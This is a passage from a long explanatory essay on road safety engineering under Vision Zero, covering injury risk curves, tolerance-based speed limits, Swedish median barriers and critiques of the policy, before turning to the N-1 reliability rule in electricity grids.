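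The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British report, notes that most studies use a 10% risk of death or serious injury, and that some deaths and life-changing injuries will still occur at that level. Lubbe and colleagues chose 10% partly because the ends of the curves are less reliable, and agreed that a goal of zero requires a risk much closer to zero. The 10% risk assumed earlier for the junction with traffic lights is not small if crashes are frequent.

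The fitted curves are unreliable at low speeds. The logistic formula fitted to Hussain and colleagues' figures still gives a pedestrian a 0.25% chance of dying at a speed of zero. By the 3/*n* rule, researchers would need about 300 crashes at a given speed, none causing serious injury, to confirm directly that the risk at that speed is below 1%. Doecke and colleagues had 1,274 vehicles for all speeds and four types of impact, so their figure of 28 km/h depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Their later study, *Travel speed and the risk of serious injury in vehicle crashes* (2021), used travel speed instead of impact speed and found a 1% risk in head-on crashes at only 17 km/h. This is surprisingly low, since drivers often brake before they hit, which makes travel speed higher than impact speed. A likely reason is that travel speed predicts injury less well, which flattens the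 curve and raises the estimated risk at low speeds.

Rizzi and colleagues avoided the choice for pedestrians by setting the acceptable impact speed at zero, reasoning that anyone a car knocks down may be seriously hurt by hitting the road. Under that limit, protecting pedestrians depends entirely on preventing collisions.

### How the curves depend on past crashes

The engineer who judges a junction unsafe despite its clean record still needs accident data, because her method relies on crashes investigated elsewhere. The faults in those data affect her method too, as they affected the curves from before 2000.

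A risk curve from one country is useful in another only if the people and vehicles are similar, which researchers can check. Swedish crash records don't include impact speeds, so before applying German curves to Sweden, Lubbe and colleagues compared the two countries' occupants and cars. Median ages and registration years differed by one year, and Swedish cars were about 200 kg heavier. They judged these differences too small to matter. Monfort and Mueller found that American pedestrians faced the same risk as Germans at speeds 20–40% lower. When they recalculated the American curve for a vehicle as low as the median car, it came close to the German one. The difference between the countries therefore seems to lie mostly in the vehicles rather than in people's bodies.

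Injury risk curves need updating because vehicles change faster than human bodies do. SUVs rose from 30% to 57% of registered American passenger vehicles between 2010 and 2023, yet until Monfort and Mueller's study, the latest American curve for pedestrians used crashes from the 1990s. An entirely new kind of vehicle would have no curve based on real crashes. Its designers would have to start from dummies, computer models and earlier test and crash data on how much force a skull or rib can take, then correct their estimates once real collisions occurred.

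## How tolerance limits become speed limits and road layouts

A road authority has to turn injury risk curves into decisions about speed limits, barriers and junctions. An engineer first lists every type of crash that a road's layout permits. For each type, she finds the highest impact speed that people should survive without serious injury and compares it with the speed of the traffic. Where traffic is too fast, she can slow it down, separate the people and vehicles that might collide, or protect them with something that absorbs part of the force. She continues until every crash that can still happen is within its limit.

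Suppose a country road has one lane in each direction, a crossroads, trees close to the edge and no footpath. Cars can collide head-on, hit each other in the side at the crossroads, slide sideways into a tree or hit someone walking. Pedestrians can withstand the least force, so while people walk in the road, the safe speed for all traffic depends on what they can survive. Once there is a separate footpath, the safe speed depends on crashes into trees, because the side of a car gives little protection against a narrow object. If the authority fells the trees, the limit comes from side impacts at the crossroads and, once those are prevented, from head-on crashes. A road's safe speed is therefore the lowest of the speeds that its remaining crash types allow, and an expensive improvement may not raise it at all if a worse danger remains.

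*Utilising Human Crash Tolerance to Design an Interim and Ultimate Safe System* (Truong, Strandroth and colleagues, 2022) applied this procedure to the roads of Victoria, in Australia. The researchers worked backwards from a network for 2050 in which any crash would carry less than a 10% risk of even a moderate injury, such as a concussion. They preferred equipment that works whatever people do, so instead of a seat-belt reminder they chose a lock that stops a car from moving until everyone is belted. They set aside cost and politics, and found that existing measures would be enough for almost everyone. The exception was motorcyclists, because nothing can guarantee that a rider wears a helmet. A tolerance limit can therefore rule out a whole form of transport when there is no acceptable way to bring it within the limit.

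### The 1999 table

Tingvall and Haworth published the best-known set of speeds derived in this way:

| Type of road and traffic | Highest travel speed |
|---|---|
| Places where cars and pedestrians may collide | 30 km/h |
| Intersections where cars may hit each other in the side | 50 km/h |
| Roads where cars may meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Roads where cars can hit only the infrastructure | 100+ km/h |

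These speeds hold only if everyone wears a seat belt, drivers keep to the limit, and the car is one of the best of its time, which in 1999 meant four stars from the European crash-testing programme Euro NCAP. The table also assumes that cars crash at their travel speed, with no braking beforehand. It doesn't account for the greater fragility of older people, although researchers already knew about it.

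Rizzi and colleagues, including Tingvall himself, wrote in 2023 that no data had existed to validate the speeds in the table and that they were closer to aspirations. Later researchers tried to measure what happens on roads that meet the conditions, but they lacked complete speed data, and individual car models differed too much.

The 70 km/h figure for head-on crashes is the most doubtful. According to *Review of the fatality risk curve for head-on car-to-car crashes*, most developed countries use it on roads without a median barrier and rely on a curve by Per Wramborg that shows a 10% risk of death at that speed. The review found that Wramborg gave no evidence for the curve, and that other studies put the 10% risk at speeds from 50 to 69 km/h. Even a sound figure would be too lenient for Vision Zero if it counted only deaths, because Vision Zero also aims to prevent serious injuries.

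### Slowing, protecting and separating

Slowing a car cuts its kinetic energy by a larger percentage than its speed, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h loses 40% of its speed but 64% of its kinetic energy, since (30/50)² = 0.36.

A barrier works by redirecting the car. Suppose a car leaves its lane at 100 km/h and meets the barrier at an angle of 20 degrees. Its speed along the barrier is 100 × cos 20°, or 94 km/h, and its speed into the barrier is 100 × sin 20°, or 34 km/h. The barrier has to stop only the sideways movement, which carries about 12% of the car's energy. The car can lose the rest gradually as it slides along, whereas a tree in the same place might stop it within a metre.

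Barriers also work only under certain conditions. For flexible wire-rope barriers, Truong and colleagues give a maximum impact angle of 25 degrees at 100 km/h, or a sideways speed of 42 km/h. Heavy vehicles must be travelling below 80 km/h and hit the barrier at less than 5 degrees. Occupants must be wearing seat belts, and the vehicle must not have rolled over before hitting the barrier.

A roundabout reduces both the speed of cars and the angle at which their paths meet. Two cars travelling at the same speed *v* on paths that meet at an angle *θ* approach each other at 2*v* × sin(*θ*/2). At a right-angled crossroads with both cars doing 80 km/h, that comes to 113 km/h. If a roundabout slows both to 30 km/h and reduces the angle to 40 degrees, they approach each other at about 21 km/h. The lower speed alone would have reduced this to 42 km/h, and the smaller angle alone to 55 km/h.

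Separating traffic can remove a type of crash altogether. A bridge prevents collisions between crossing vehicles, and a median barrier prevents collisions with oncoming cars. Under the Dutch vision of Sustainable Safety, vehicles that share a road at medium and high speeds should have similar mass, speed and direction. *Safe System*, a guide from PIARC, the world association of road authorities, lists this principle as "homogeneity". Lorries and bicycles may therefore share a street only if all traffic moves slowly.

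Engineers can use the same kind of reasoning to work out how far apart to keep pedestrians and cars. Truong and colleagues considered someone who runs off the pavement at 10 km/h in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The car needs 1.5 to 2 seconds to stop, and in that time the runner covers about five metres. The pavement must be about that far from the nearest lane, or have a fence. Few existing streets have that much room, and a fence makes a shopping street less pleasant to walk in.

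### Rating a road without counting crashes

Once an authority knows what a safe road looks like at each speed, it can inspect its roads instead of waiting for accidents. Tingvall and Haworth proposed rating each road on four features: roadsides, separation between lanes, intersections and provision for unprotected road users. A road gets the top rating if it meets their table's requirements for the speed people drive on it. Intermediate grades give an authority credit for smaller improvements.

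At 90 km/h, the country road in the earlier example would fail on all four features, even if nobody had ever crashed there. An inspector would know what to do about each failure, and could rate the road again after any change without waiting several years for new accident data.

Road authorities now use ratings of this kind. The Road Safety Foundation helped develop the protocols of the International Road Assessment Programme, which gives roads star ratings based on their features. The Foundation's surveys and modelling supported almost £200 million of investment in nearly 100 local main roads in England.

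An inspector can miss any danger that isn't on the form. The slippery stretch near a bar in Elvik's example might pass on all four of the original features, and only its crash record would show the danger. The ratings can also be wrong if the speeds they are based on are wrong. If 70 km/h is too fast for a head-on crash, a road with a top rating at that speed is still dangerous.

### The 2023 revision

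Rizzi and colleagues were seven road safety experts from Sweden's transport administration, an insurer, consultancies, and companies that make safety equipment. They discussed one type of crash, or "load case", at a time and agreed on a safe speed for each. Crash data guided them, but they reasoned mostly from what cars and people should be able to withstand. They imagined roads where every motor vehicle was built in 2030 or later, which they expected Sweden to have by about 2050.

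They assumed that such cars would brake automatically, reaching full braking about half a second after detecting a danger. Each car would also limit its speed so that it could always stop within its sensor horizon, the distance it covers in three seconds. The driver could override the steering but not this speed control. They also assumed that everyone would still wear a seat belt.

The effect of the three-second rule depends on grip. At speed *v*, the horizon is 3*v* metres away. The car travels 0.5*v* before it brakes fully and then needs *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *a* is its deceleration. It can stop in time if *v* is no more than 5*a*. On dry asphalt, with a deceleration of 8.8 metres per second squared, this allows 158 km/h, so the rule hardly restricts anyone with a clear view. If ice cuts the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 36 km/h. The rule does little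 against an oncoming car that swerves across the centre line, which is why the experts still expected head-on crashes.

The experts accepted no impact with a pedestrian at any speed, so cars would move at walking pace where people and cars mix freely, and wherever parked cars could hide someone about to step out, as on many ordinary city streets. Cars could travel at 40 km/h only where their sensors had a clear view and no pedestrian could reach their path within one to two seconds.

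| Type of road and traffic | Highest travel speed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian priority areas | 5–7 km/h | People may step out without warning |
| Mixed urban traffic with clear sightlines | 40 km/h | Cars must be able to stop for pedestrians |
| Roads without median and roadside barriers | 50–80 km/h | 80 if only cars can meet head-on, 50 with heavy vehicles |
| Roads with continuous barriers | 100+ km/h | Cars can hit only the barriers |
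| Intersections | 40–60 km/h | 60 for cars, 40 with heavy vehicles or motorcycles |

The experts also considered dangers that the 1999 table left out. A car that slides sideways into a tree should hit it at no more than 30 km/h, but a road with a few metres of clear ground beside it might allow 60 km/h because the car could slow down before reaching anything solid. A moose hits the windscreen, where a car is weak, and the experts set the highest acceptable impact speed at 60 km/h. That is also the speed limit on unfenced roads through moose country, unless the authority clears the roadside well enough for drivers to see the animal and brake.

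### Why the limits moved when bodies did not

The human body was no tougher in 2023 than in 1999, yet the speed for roads with possible head-on crashes rose from 70 to 80 km/h. Two things stand between the speed of travel and the force on a body. The car may brake before the crash, and its structure, belts and airbags absorb part of the force during it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

safe travel speed = tolerable impact speed + speed removed by braking.

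The 1999 figure for head-on crashes was 70 + 0, meaning a tolerable impact speed of 70 km/h and no reduction from braking before impact. In 2011, a group that included Tingvall changed it to 60 + 20, which Rizzi and colleagues kept. For pedestrians with a clear view, 30 + 0 became 0 + 40. In both cases, the experts lowered the impact speed they would tolerate and raised the travel speed, which is the sum of the two numbers, because they now counted on braking.

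The tolerable impact speed also depends on the vehicles. For side impacts, the experts accepted a delta-v of 40 km/h, which they said was too much for even today's best cars but should be tolerable in cars of 2030. They assumed cars would weigh between 1,500 and 3,500 kg. If the heaviest hits the lightest in the side at 60 km/h, the lighter car's delta-v is about 42 km/h (60 × 3,500/5,000), close to the limit. A lorry is so much heavier that a car it hits takes on nearly all of its speed, so lorries may cross at no more than 40 km/h.

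Every km/h gained in this way depends on equipment working. The Road Safety Foundation doubted that braking would reliably remove 20 km/h before a head-on crash. The figure comes from a calculation in which both cars detect the danger one second before impact, start braking 0.2 seconds later and reach full braking force half a second after that. Each car then loses about 21 km/h. With half a second's warning and otherwise the same assumptions, each loses only about 3 km/h. German data show an average loss of 10 km/h in real collisions between cars.

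The Foundation's own panel of experts therefore assumed no braking. It settled on 30 mph (48 km/h) for British roads where only cars can meet head-on, and 20 mph where cars share the road with heavy goods vehicles. Johan Strandroth sat on both panels, so the gap between 48 and 80 km/h probably reflects the choice between today's cars and those expected in 2030 more than different views of what the human body can tolerate.

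### Testing the 60 km/h judgement

The 80 km/h limit rests on the experts' belief that two cars of 2030 can collide head-on at 60 km/h each without seriously injuring the people inside. Measured risk curves for existing cars give mixed support for this belief. Doecke and colleagues put the speed for a 10% risk of serious injury at 53 km/h, while Lubbe and colleagues put it at 75 km/h (with a 95% interval from 65 to 90). An earlier study by Lubbe's group put it at 56 km/h, and an Australian analysis by Jurewicz and others put it at only 30 km/h.

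On Doecke and colleagues' curve, an impact at 60 km/h carries about an 18% risk of serious injury. The 2024 curves from Lubbe and colleagues imply a risk of roughly 6%, but also about a 25% risk of at least a moderate injury, and some of those moderate injuries would last. So an impact at 60 km/h in today's cars is usually survivable, but it does not meet the experts' standard of a very low risk of serious injury.

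A stricter standard would lower the speed considerably. *Towards updated safe speeds using new speed-injury risk curves* (Doecke, 2023) calculated example speeds for acceptable risks of 2% to 5% and found that the safe speed for head-on crashes was particularly low. On the 2020 curve, those risks correspond to impacts at about 35 to 45 km/h. *Safe speed limits for a safe system* used Australian police records to compare death rates on roads with different speed limits. It found that the limit would have to be 50 km/h to keep deaths to one in every 100 head-on crashes.

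Lubbe and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their results confirmed the 80 km/h limit. They took the cautious end of their interval, 65 km/h, and added 20 km/h for braking. This supports the limit only if one accepts a 10% risk of serious injury, disregards moderate injuries and assumes that braking will reduce speed by that 20 km/h. The study was also not an independent check, since Lubbe was one of the seven experts and works for Autoliv, which sells safety equipment to carmakers.

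Sweden has cut the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h on roads where cars can meet head-on. This is an improvement, but if two cars travelling at 80 km/h collide head-on without braking, the risk of serious injury is about 12% on Lubbe and colleagues' curve and 59% on Doecke and colleagues'. Crashes between today's cars can't disprove a prediction about cars of 2030, but they are relevant to the limit Sweden has set for present traffic. Where a median barrier prevents head-on crashes, Sweden allows up to 120 km/h.

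## Whether roads designed this way have fewer deaths

Sweden's central barriers provide the best evidence that designing roads from human tolerance saves lives. In the 1990s, the country had about 3,700 km of main road roughly 13 metres wide, with only paint between fast traffic in opposite directions. These roads made up 14% of the main network's length. VTI's *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers* (2009) puts their toll at almost 100 deaths and 400 severe injuries a year. The deaths were nearly a quarter of all those on national roads. VTI, the state transport institute, had opposed Vision Zero in 1997.

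In 1998, the road administration began to divide these roads with a steel-cable barrier. The resulting "2+1 roads" have two lanes in one direction and one in the other, and the extra lane changes sides every 1 to 3 km so that drivers in both directions can overtake. Tingvall recalls that only 0.3% of the residents asked near the first one, outside Gävle, were in favour at first. Within weeks of the opening, several drivers had hit the barrier without injury.

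### What the barriers did

The first barrier went onto a stretch of road with many earlier fatal crashes, according to *Median Barriers*, a page by Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration. Deaths there might well have fallen anyway through regression to the mean. This problem affected later roads less, because Sweden was converting a whole class of road. *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median* (2020), a case study by the International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP), describes the barrier on one such road as part of a large-scale policy and not simply a response to recent crashes.

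The case study also reproduces VTI's main results, which compare deaths and serious injuries per kilometre driven, including those at junctions, with the normal rate for undivided roads of the same kind.

| Type of road | Speed limit | Reduction in deaths and serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway with barrier | 90 km/h | 62% |
| Expressway with barrier | 110 km/h | 57% |
| Ordinary 2+1 road with barrier | 90 km/h | 63% |
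| Ordinary 2+1 road with barrier | 110 km/h | 39% |
| 2+1 road with painted line only | 90 km/h | 31% |

The painted road has alternating lanes but no barrier, and its reduction is only half that of the ordinary 90 km/h road with a barrier. Ordinary roads with a 110 km/h limit had a much smaller reduction than those with a 90 km/h limit, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

*Traffic safety effects of narrow 2+1 roads with median barrier in Sweden* (Vadeby, 2016) found that deaths and serious injuries fell by 50% after roads 9 to 10 metres wide were converted, even though almost all of them also had their speed limit raised from 90 to 100 km/h. The study compared the roads before and after conversion, which is a stronger design than comparing them with normal rates, because the converted roads may have been unusual to begin with. It used a control group to remove the effects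 of the general safety trend and changes in traffic volume. Safer cars should have helped both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. A limited check for regression to the mean gave very similar results, but the period after conversion was still short.

Injury crashes fell by only 21% on the same roads. The number of people killed or seriously injured per injury crash fell by 38%, and together the two reductions account for the total fall in deaths and serious injuries (0.79 × 0.62 = 0.49). On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the benefit therefore came from milder crashes and one-third from fewer crashes, as designers who work from tolerance limits would expect.

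Statistical corrections can reduce the estimated benefit of rebuilding a road. In *An Empirical Bayes before-after evaluation*, Elvik and colleagues (2017) studied an undivided two-lane road in Norway that engineers had rebuilt as a divided four-lane motorway. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 85%, from 71 in seven years before the rebuilding to 11 in seven years after it. After allowing for the long-term trend and regression to the mean, they estimated that the rebuilding had reduced these casualties by 75%. Without the rebuilding, the road would therefore have had about 44 such casualties in the later period, rather than 71.

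The most quoted figure for the Swedish barriers is an 80% cut in deaths, but an early count behind it included only 11 deaths, so chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 64% to 90%. Trafikverket (2019) found that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury fell by 40–50% on these roads, although the planners had worried about motorcyclists hitting the cables.

### Roundabouts and cyclists

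The roundabout figures that impressed Tingvall in 1995 have held up well for people in cars. In 2001, Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues applied the empirical Bayes method to 23 American junctions where roundabouts had replaced stop signs or traffic lights. Crashes of all kinds fell by about 40% and injury crashes by about 80%. The estimated fall in deaths and incapacitating injuries was about 90%, but this estimate is based on few cases.

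Replacing a junction with a roundabout can make it more dangerous for cyclists. A 2008 study of 91 roundabouts in Flanders, Belgium, used unconverted junctions as a comparison group and found 27% more injury crashes involving cyclists after conversion. A collision at a speed and angle that a car body can absorb may still injure a cyclist, and drivers entering a roundabout may overlook cyclists. This is a fair engineering objection. If cyclists use a junction, its design has to start from what they can withstand or give them a separate route.

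### Slower streets

A lower speed limit protects people only if drivers slow down. London's 20 mph (32 km/h) zones use humps and narrowed lanes, and a 2009 study of twenty years of records found that they cut casualties by about 42%, after allowing for the general decline. Some English towns only put up signs, and a 2018 study for the Department for Transport found that median speeds there fell by less than 1 mph, with no clear change in collisions.

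Wales tried the cheaper method nationally in September 2023, when it lowered the default speed limit on built-up streets from 30 to 20 mph, mostly without rebuilding them. Average speeds fell by only a few miles an hour, but police recorded about a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads in the following year. The two kinds of road have to be counted together because so many streets moved from one limit to the other. Over the same period, casualties across Great Britain fell by only a few per cent.

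This is better evidence than a before-and-after count of a few dangerous streets, because Wales didn't choose streets for their bad records. But it covers only one country over a short period, and some drivers may have moved to other roads. A modest drop in speed could plausibly have an effect this large, since on Hussain and colleagues' curve a pedestrian hit at 48 km/h has about a 25% risk of death, compared with 15% at 42 km/h.

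Helsinki had no road deaths in the twelve months to July 2025, compared with around 30 a year in the 1980s. More than half of its streets have a 30 km/h limit. The drop is far too large to be luck, but one year without deaths is weak evidence about the current risk, because a city that averages two deaths a year will have none in about one year in seven. Helsinki also redesigned streets, added speed cameras and improved public transport, and the total number of deaths isn't enough to determine how much each measure contributed.

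These studies test individual measures. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to validate the 1999 table of speeds as a whole failed for lack of data. The evidence for barriers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular speed in the table.

### Sweden's total since 1997

In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. The number was still 397 in 2008 and dropped to 358 in 2009, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2009* (2010). It was 221 in 2019 and 229 in 2023. Part of the fall is due to a change in counting, as Sweden has excluded suicides from the official figure since 2010.

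Sweden's record on its interim targets is mixed. Parliament wanted no more than 270 road deaths in 2007, and there were 471. The target for 2020 was at most 220, and Sweden met it with 204, though the pandemic reduced travel that year. The current target is to halve deaths by 2030. The transport administration expects this to be difficult, according to Eveby and Håkansson (2024), two Swedish road safety consultants who reviewed the policy for *World Transport Policy and Practice*.

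Swedish road deaths fell almost as fast before Vision Zero as after it, which makes it hard to credit the policy with the whole improvement. From about 1,300 in 1966, deaths fell by roughly 2.8% a year until 1997, then by about 3.3% a year until 2023. Vision Zero may have sustained the decline as the easy remedies ran out and progress became harder, or the decline may have continued anyway. The totals alone can't show which. Tingvall himself accepts that many of the same measures could have come without the policy.

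The barriers can account for only part of the fall in deaths. If they prevented 80% of the deaths on those 3,700 km of wide roads, they would have saved about 80 lives a year, or a quarter of the 312 by which annual deaths fell between 1997 and 2023. Even this is probably too high, because safer cars would have prevented some of the same deaths.

Cars changed a great deal over those years. In a 2008 study cited by Eveby and Håkansson, 97.5% of drivers wore a belt in cars with a reminder, against 85.8% in cars without one, so the share driving unbelted was about four-fifths lower. Another Swedish study found that systems that warn or steer when a driver drifts out of lane cut head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes by about 30%. Vision Zero's supporters pressed carmakers to fit reminders and helped start the European crash-test ratings, so some of the credit for these changes belongs to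 the policy, though not to road design.

Enforcement also affects road deaths. Fewer than 5% of vehicles exceed the limit where Sweden has placed a speed camera. Traffic volume can raise or lower the number of deaths, so a national death count is a poor measure of any single cause. Vadeby's control group helps separate the effect of one cause from the others.

Serious injuries are even harder to track, because Swedish hospitals have had to report them only since 2021. Cyclists falling or crashing alone and rear-end collisions between cars together account for just over half. Pedestrians who slip and fall would be the largest group if the official definition of a road accident included them. A planner who considers only collisions will miss much of this harm. It has little to do with the speed of cars, and the remedy may be to clear ice or sweep up gravel.

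### American cities that adopted the name

New York was the first American city to adopt Vision Zero, in 2014. Its road deaths fell from about 300 in 2013 to just over 200 in 2018, but by 2021 they were back above 250. Los Angeles followed in 2015 and promised to reach zero by 2025, but deaths there rose from 186 in 2015 to about 300 in 2024. Road deaths nationwide rose by only about a tenth over the same period, so the national trend doesn't explain the increase.

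Los Angeles mostly didn't build what the method requires. In 2017, it removed lanes from several roads around Playa del Rey to slow traffic, then restored the lanes within months, after drivers protested. For years, California law also tied enforceable speed limits to the speed that 85% of drivers kept below. Limits set that way depend on how fast drivers choose to go rather than on what a pedestrian can survive.

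New York rebuilt some streets and lowered its default limit to 25 mph (40 km/h), still above the 30 km/h that Tingvall and Haworth gave for places where cars may hit pedestrians. The city also relied on the police. Do Lee, who studied New York's delivery workers, counted more than 900 electric bicycles that officers confiscated in 2017 and nearly 1,800 criminal summonses, mostly against immigrants, although these bicycles caused few injuries. Critics such as Lee object that this kind of policing harms black and immigrant residents most. They are right that it is unjust. It also departs from the original policy, which held designers responsible for users' mistakes.

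Hoboken, a city of about 60,000 people across the river from New York, went seven years from early 2017 without a road death. It had kept parked cars away from corners so that drivers and pedestrians could see each other, and had extended pavements at crossings. By the 3/*n* rule, seven years without a death rule out an average above roughly one death every two years and four months. Hoboken is small and dense, so there may never have been many deaths for these changes to prevent.

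A fair test would specify in advance which features count, such as a 30 km/h limit where people mix with cars, and then compare deaths on streets with and without them. Otherwise, every failure could be explained away by saying that the city never really tried. The American totals show that a city can adopt the goal and leave most of its dangerous roads as they were, but they don't show whether the engineering works.

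### The argument about money

Elvik, who found little support for the claims about blackspot treatment, was also an early critic of Vision Zero. In 1999, he argued that a society that puts road safety above everything else must take money from other things that keep people alive, so total deaths could rise. If rebuilding a lane cost SEK 100 million for each death prevented and a hospital programme cost SEK 10 million, moving SEK 100 million from the hospital to the road would save one life instead of ten.

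The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others who defend Vision Zero reply that it never gave safety absolute priority. If it had, Sweden would have had to stop all traffic in 1997. They compare it with the law on manslaughter, where no government aims for an economically optimal number of killings even though every police force has a limited budget. They argue that officials may trade safety against other goods for now, but should treat each compromise as temporary and keep looking for a way to end it.

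This reply answers the charge of fanaticism but doesn't solve the practical problem. An official with SEK 100 million still has to choose between the lane and the hospital this year. Knowing that any choice is regrettable doesn't help her decide, but Elvik's method does.

Tingvall instead answers that safety became cheaper. In 1995, Sweden had to invest about SEK 3 billion to save one life a year, and five years later it could do so for SEK 300 million. He concludes that experience has disproved the economists' assumption that each further life costs more to save, but it hasn't, because a new method can lower the cost of everything it applies to and still leave the last lives the most expensive to save. His figures are, however, evidence against any 1995 estimate of the cost of reaching zero deaths that was based on the remedies then in use.

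Many of these measures pass economists' cost-benefit test. iRAP forecast that 2+1 roads with barriers would bring benefits worth three to six times their cost in several countries. In India, preventing each death or serious injury would cost about $3,200. On the Australian roads in the same forecasts, the figure was $229,000, and the benefits only about equalled the costs. A planner who goes by tolerance limits alone would build the barrier in both places, while one with a limited budget would do well to start in India. Both can use the same injury risk curves, so their dispute is about ethics rather than engineering.

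### A goal nobody expects to reach

Others object that zero is impossible and that an impossible goal discourages the people who work towards it. In the mid-2000s, researchers interviewed 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, and most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Robert Long, writing about workplaces in 2012, argued that absolute goals prime people to fail. Morgan (2018) claimed that 25–30% of fatal and serious crashes in the Australian state of Victoria would remain even with automatic braking and lower urban speed limits, though he published no details of the case studies behind that figure.

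Hansson and colleagues answered in 2007 that a goal only has to be something people can move closer to and tell when they have. Nobody expects to achieve complete equality or freedom either, but political movements have used both goals to decide what to do next. This seems right as far as it goes. An official who cuts deaths from 541 to 229 has done something worthwhile, even if deaths never reach zero.

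The psychological claim is harder to dismiss because it is about how people behave, and it may be true in only some offices. Sweden's interim targets partly address the problem by giving officials a number they might reach. The engineering rule avoids it because a road agency can finish separating traffic on a particular road, or making crashes at a junction survivable, even if the country never reaches zero.

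### Freedom and lost time

Some critics think the state has no business removing risks that people accept. Beate Elvebakk compared driving with skiing and fishing, which also kill people who chose to take part. The transport researcher Richard Allsop made a similar point: "Safety is for living: living is much more than just keeping safe." The comparison with skiing and fishing is weak because most people have to travel, they can't control how oncoming drivers behave, and some of the people in danger, such as children on pavements, never accepted the risk.

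Elvebakk's point about technology is better. A driver can break a law against drunk driving and face the penalty, but an alcohol lock keeps the car from starting. Defenders reply that drunk or speeding drivers endanger others, so stopping them isn't paternalism. That reply holds for alcohol locks and speed control, but it is much weaker for a lock that keeps a car still until everyone is belted, because an unbelted adult mostly endangers himself. The Victorian study that found no acceptable way to protect motorcyclists raises the question of paternalism more sharply. Engineers can establish that a helmetless rider won't survive a crash, but whether to let him ride is an ethical and political decision.

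Lower speeds also make journeys longer, even for people who don't want to take risks. Driving 10 km at 80 instead of 90 km/h takes 50 seconds longer. On a road with 10,000 vehicles a day, that adds up to about 50,000 hours a year. Almost half a million people signed a petition against the Welsh 20 mph limit, and it would be wrong to treat their time as worthless.

Vision Zero's approach is to spend money on making roads safer so that speeds can rise again. On the narrow roads in Vadeby's study, drivers gained 10 km/h while deaths and serious injuries halved. This is rarely possible on city streets, because a barrier would block people who need to cross. Sweden still has a 50 km/h limit on just over 11,000 km of urban roads, and its transport administration wants to lower it to 30 or 40 km/h. Trips on most of these roads will take longer.

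## The N-1 rule in electricity grids

The N-1 rule requires a high-voltage grid to stay within its operating limits after losing any one element on a list. N stands for all the elements in service, such as lines, transformers and power stations. To find weak points before they cause a blackout, operators assume that some part of the grid will fail in the next few minutes, check by computer whether the rest could carry on, and change the flows if it couldn't.

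The European Union wrote the N-1 rule into its 2017 guideline on running transmission systems. After a listed failure, the elements still working must be able to handle the new situation without breaching any security limit. *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Reliability Criteria* (Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues, 2018) adds that the operator must manage this without cutting off customers. In North America, the planning standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sorts failures into categories and sets out, for each, what the grid must withstand and when the operator may cut off customers.

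### What the limits protect

Heat mostly determines how much current a line can safely carry. The heat produced in a wire grows with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A hot line stretches and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current can jump to the ground. Automatic switches then disconnect the line, and its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may overheat in turn.

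Voltage has to stay within a band. If it drops too far, motors stall and draw more current. If it rises too far, insulation can fail, and power stations disconnect to avoid damage. Frequency is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America, and it stays steady only while generation matches demand. When a power station drops out, the remaining generators slow down until extra output makes up the difference. Generators must also turn in step. After a disturbance they swing back and forth as if joined by springs, and the swings have to die away.

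### Three lines to a city

Suppose three identical lines run from a group of power stations to a city, and each can carry 500 MW without overheating. Together they can carry 1,500 MW. But if one failed at that flow, the other two would have to take 750 MW each, so under N-1 the operator allows only 1,000 MW. Each line then normally carries about 333 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 500 MW each, which is their limit.

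Nobody in the city notices the failure, but the grid is no longer secure. If another line failed, the last one would have to carry all 1,000 MW, twice its limit. The operator therefore has to reduce the flow to 500 MW, usually by turning down the distant power stations and starting others nearer the city. If no nearby stations are available, the operator may have to cut off some customers.

With *n* identical lines of capacity *c*, the N-1 limit is (*n* − 1) × *c*. Two lines can therefore carry only half their combined capacity, and ten lines 90% of it.

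Real lines are rarely identical, and power divides between them according to their impedance (roughly, how strongly each line opposes the current) rather than their ratings. Suppose all three lines still have a 500 MW limit, but one has half the impedance of each of the others. It takes half the total flow and the others take a quarter each. If one of those others fails, the low-impedance line has to carry two-thirds of the total. The N-1 limit therefore drops to 750 MW, because two-thirds of 750 MW is 500 MW.

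### The contingency list and the time limit

Each operator keeps a contingency list of the failures that the grid must withstand. Software simulates each one on a model of the grid, often every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single failures to simulate, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Guarding against every pair would also be expensive, because the three identical lines could then carry only 500 MW in total.

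Preparing for one failure at a time makes sense if failures are independent, because a second will seldom happen before the operator has dealt with the first. Suppose each of two lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if the lines hang from the same pylons and one failure in a hundred brings down both, the chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher. In such common-cause failures, the second line provides no backup. The European guideline therefore adds some of them to the list, and NERC's planning standard has a category for two circuits on the same towers.

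The number of failures a grid must withstand also varies from place to place. Heylen and colleagues report that parts of the United Kingdom use N-2, which covers the loss of two independent elements at once, while some remote parts of Norway use N-0, under which a single failure may leave people without power. Some operators apply N-1-1, which covers two losses with time to adjust the grid between them.

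The European guideline requires operators to restore security as soon as possible after a failure, but sets no fixed deadline. Operators need not meet N-1 while they prepare and carry out the remedy. In North America, operators have at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of any limit that protects a wide area from cascading failure. Wires take time to heat up, so many lines have a higher short-term rating that covers part of this period.

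The 1,000 MW limit does not depend on how often the lines fail, so it applies from the day they open. In this respect, N-1 resembles the rule that no foreseeable crash should be more severe than a person can tolerate. Outage records mainly help operators decide which failures to plan for. Some European operators leave out very rare failures, and some treat extreme weather differently because failures are more likely then.

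### The case for using probabilities

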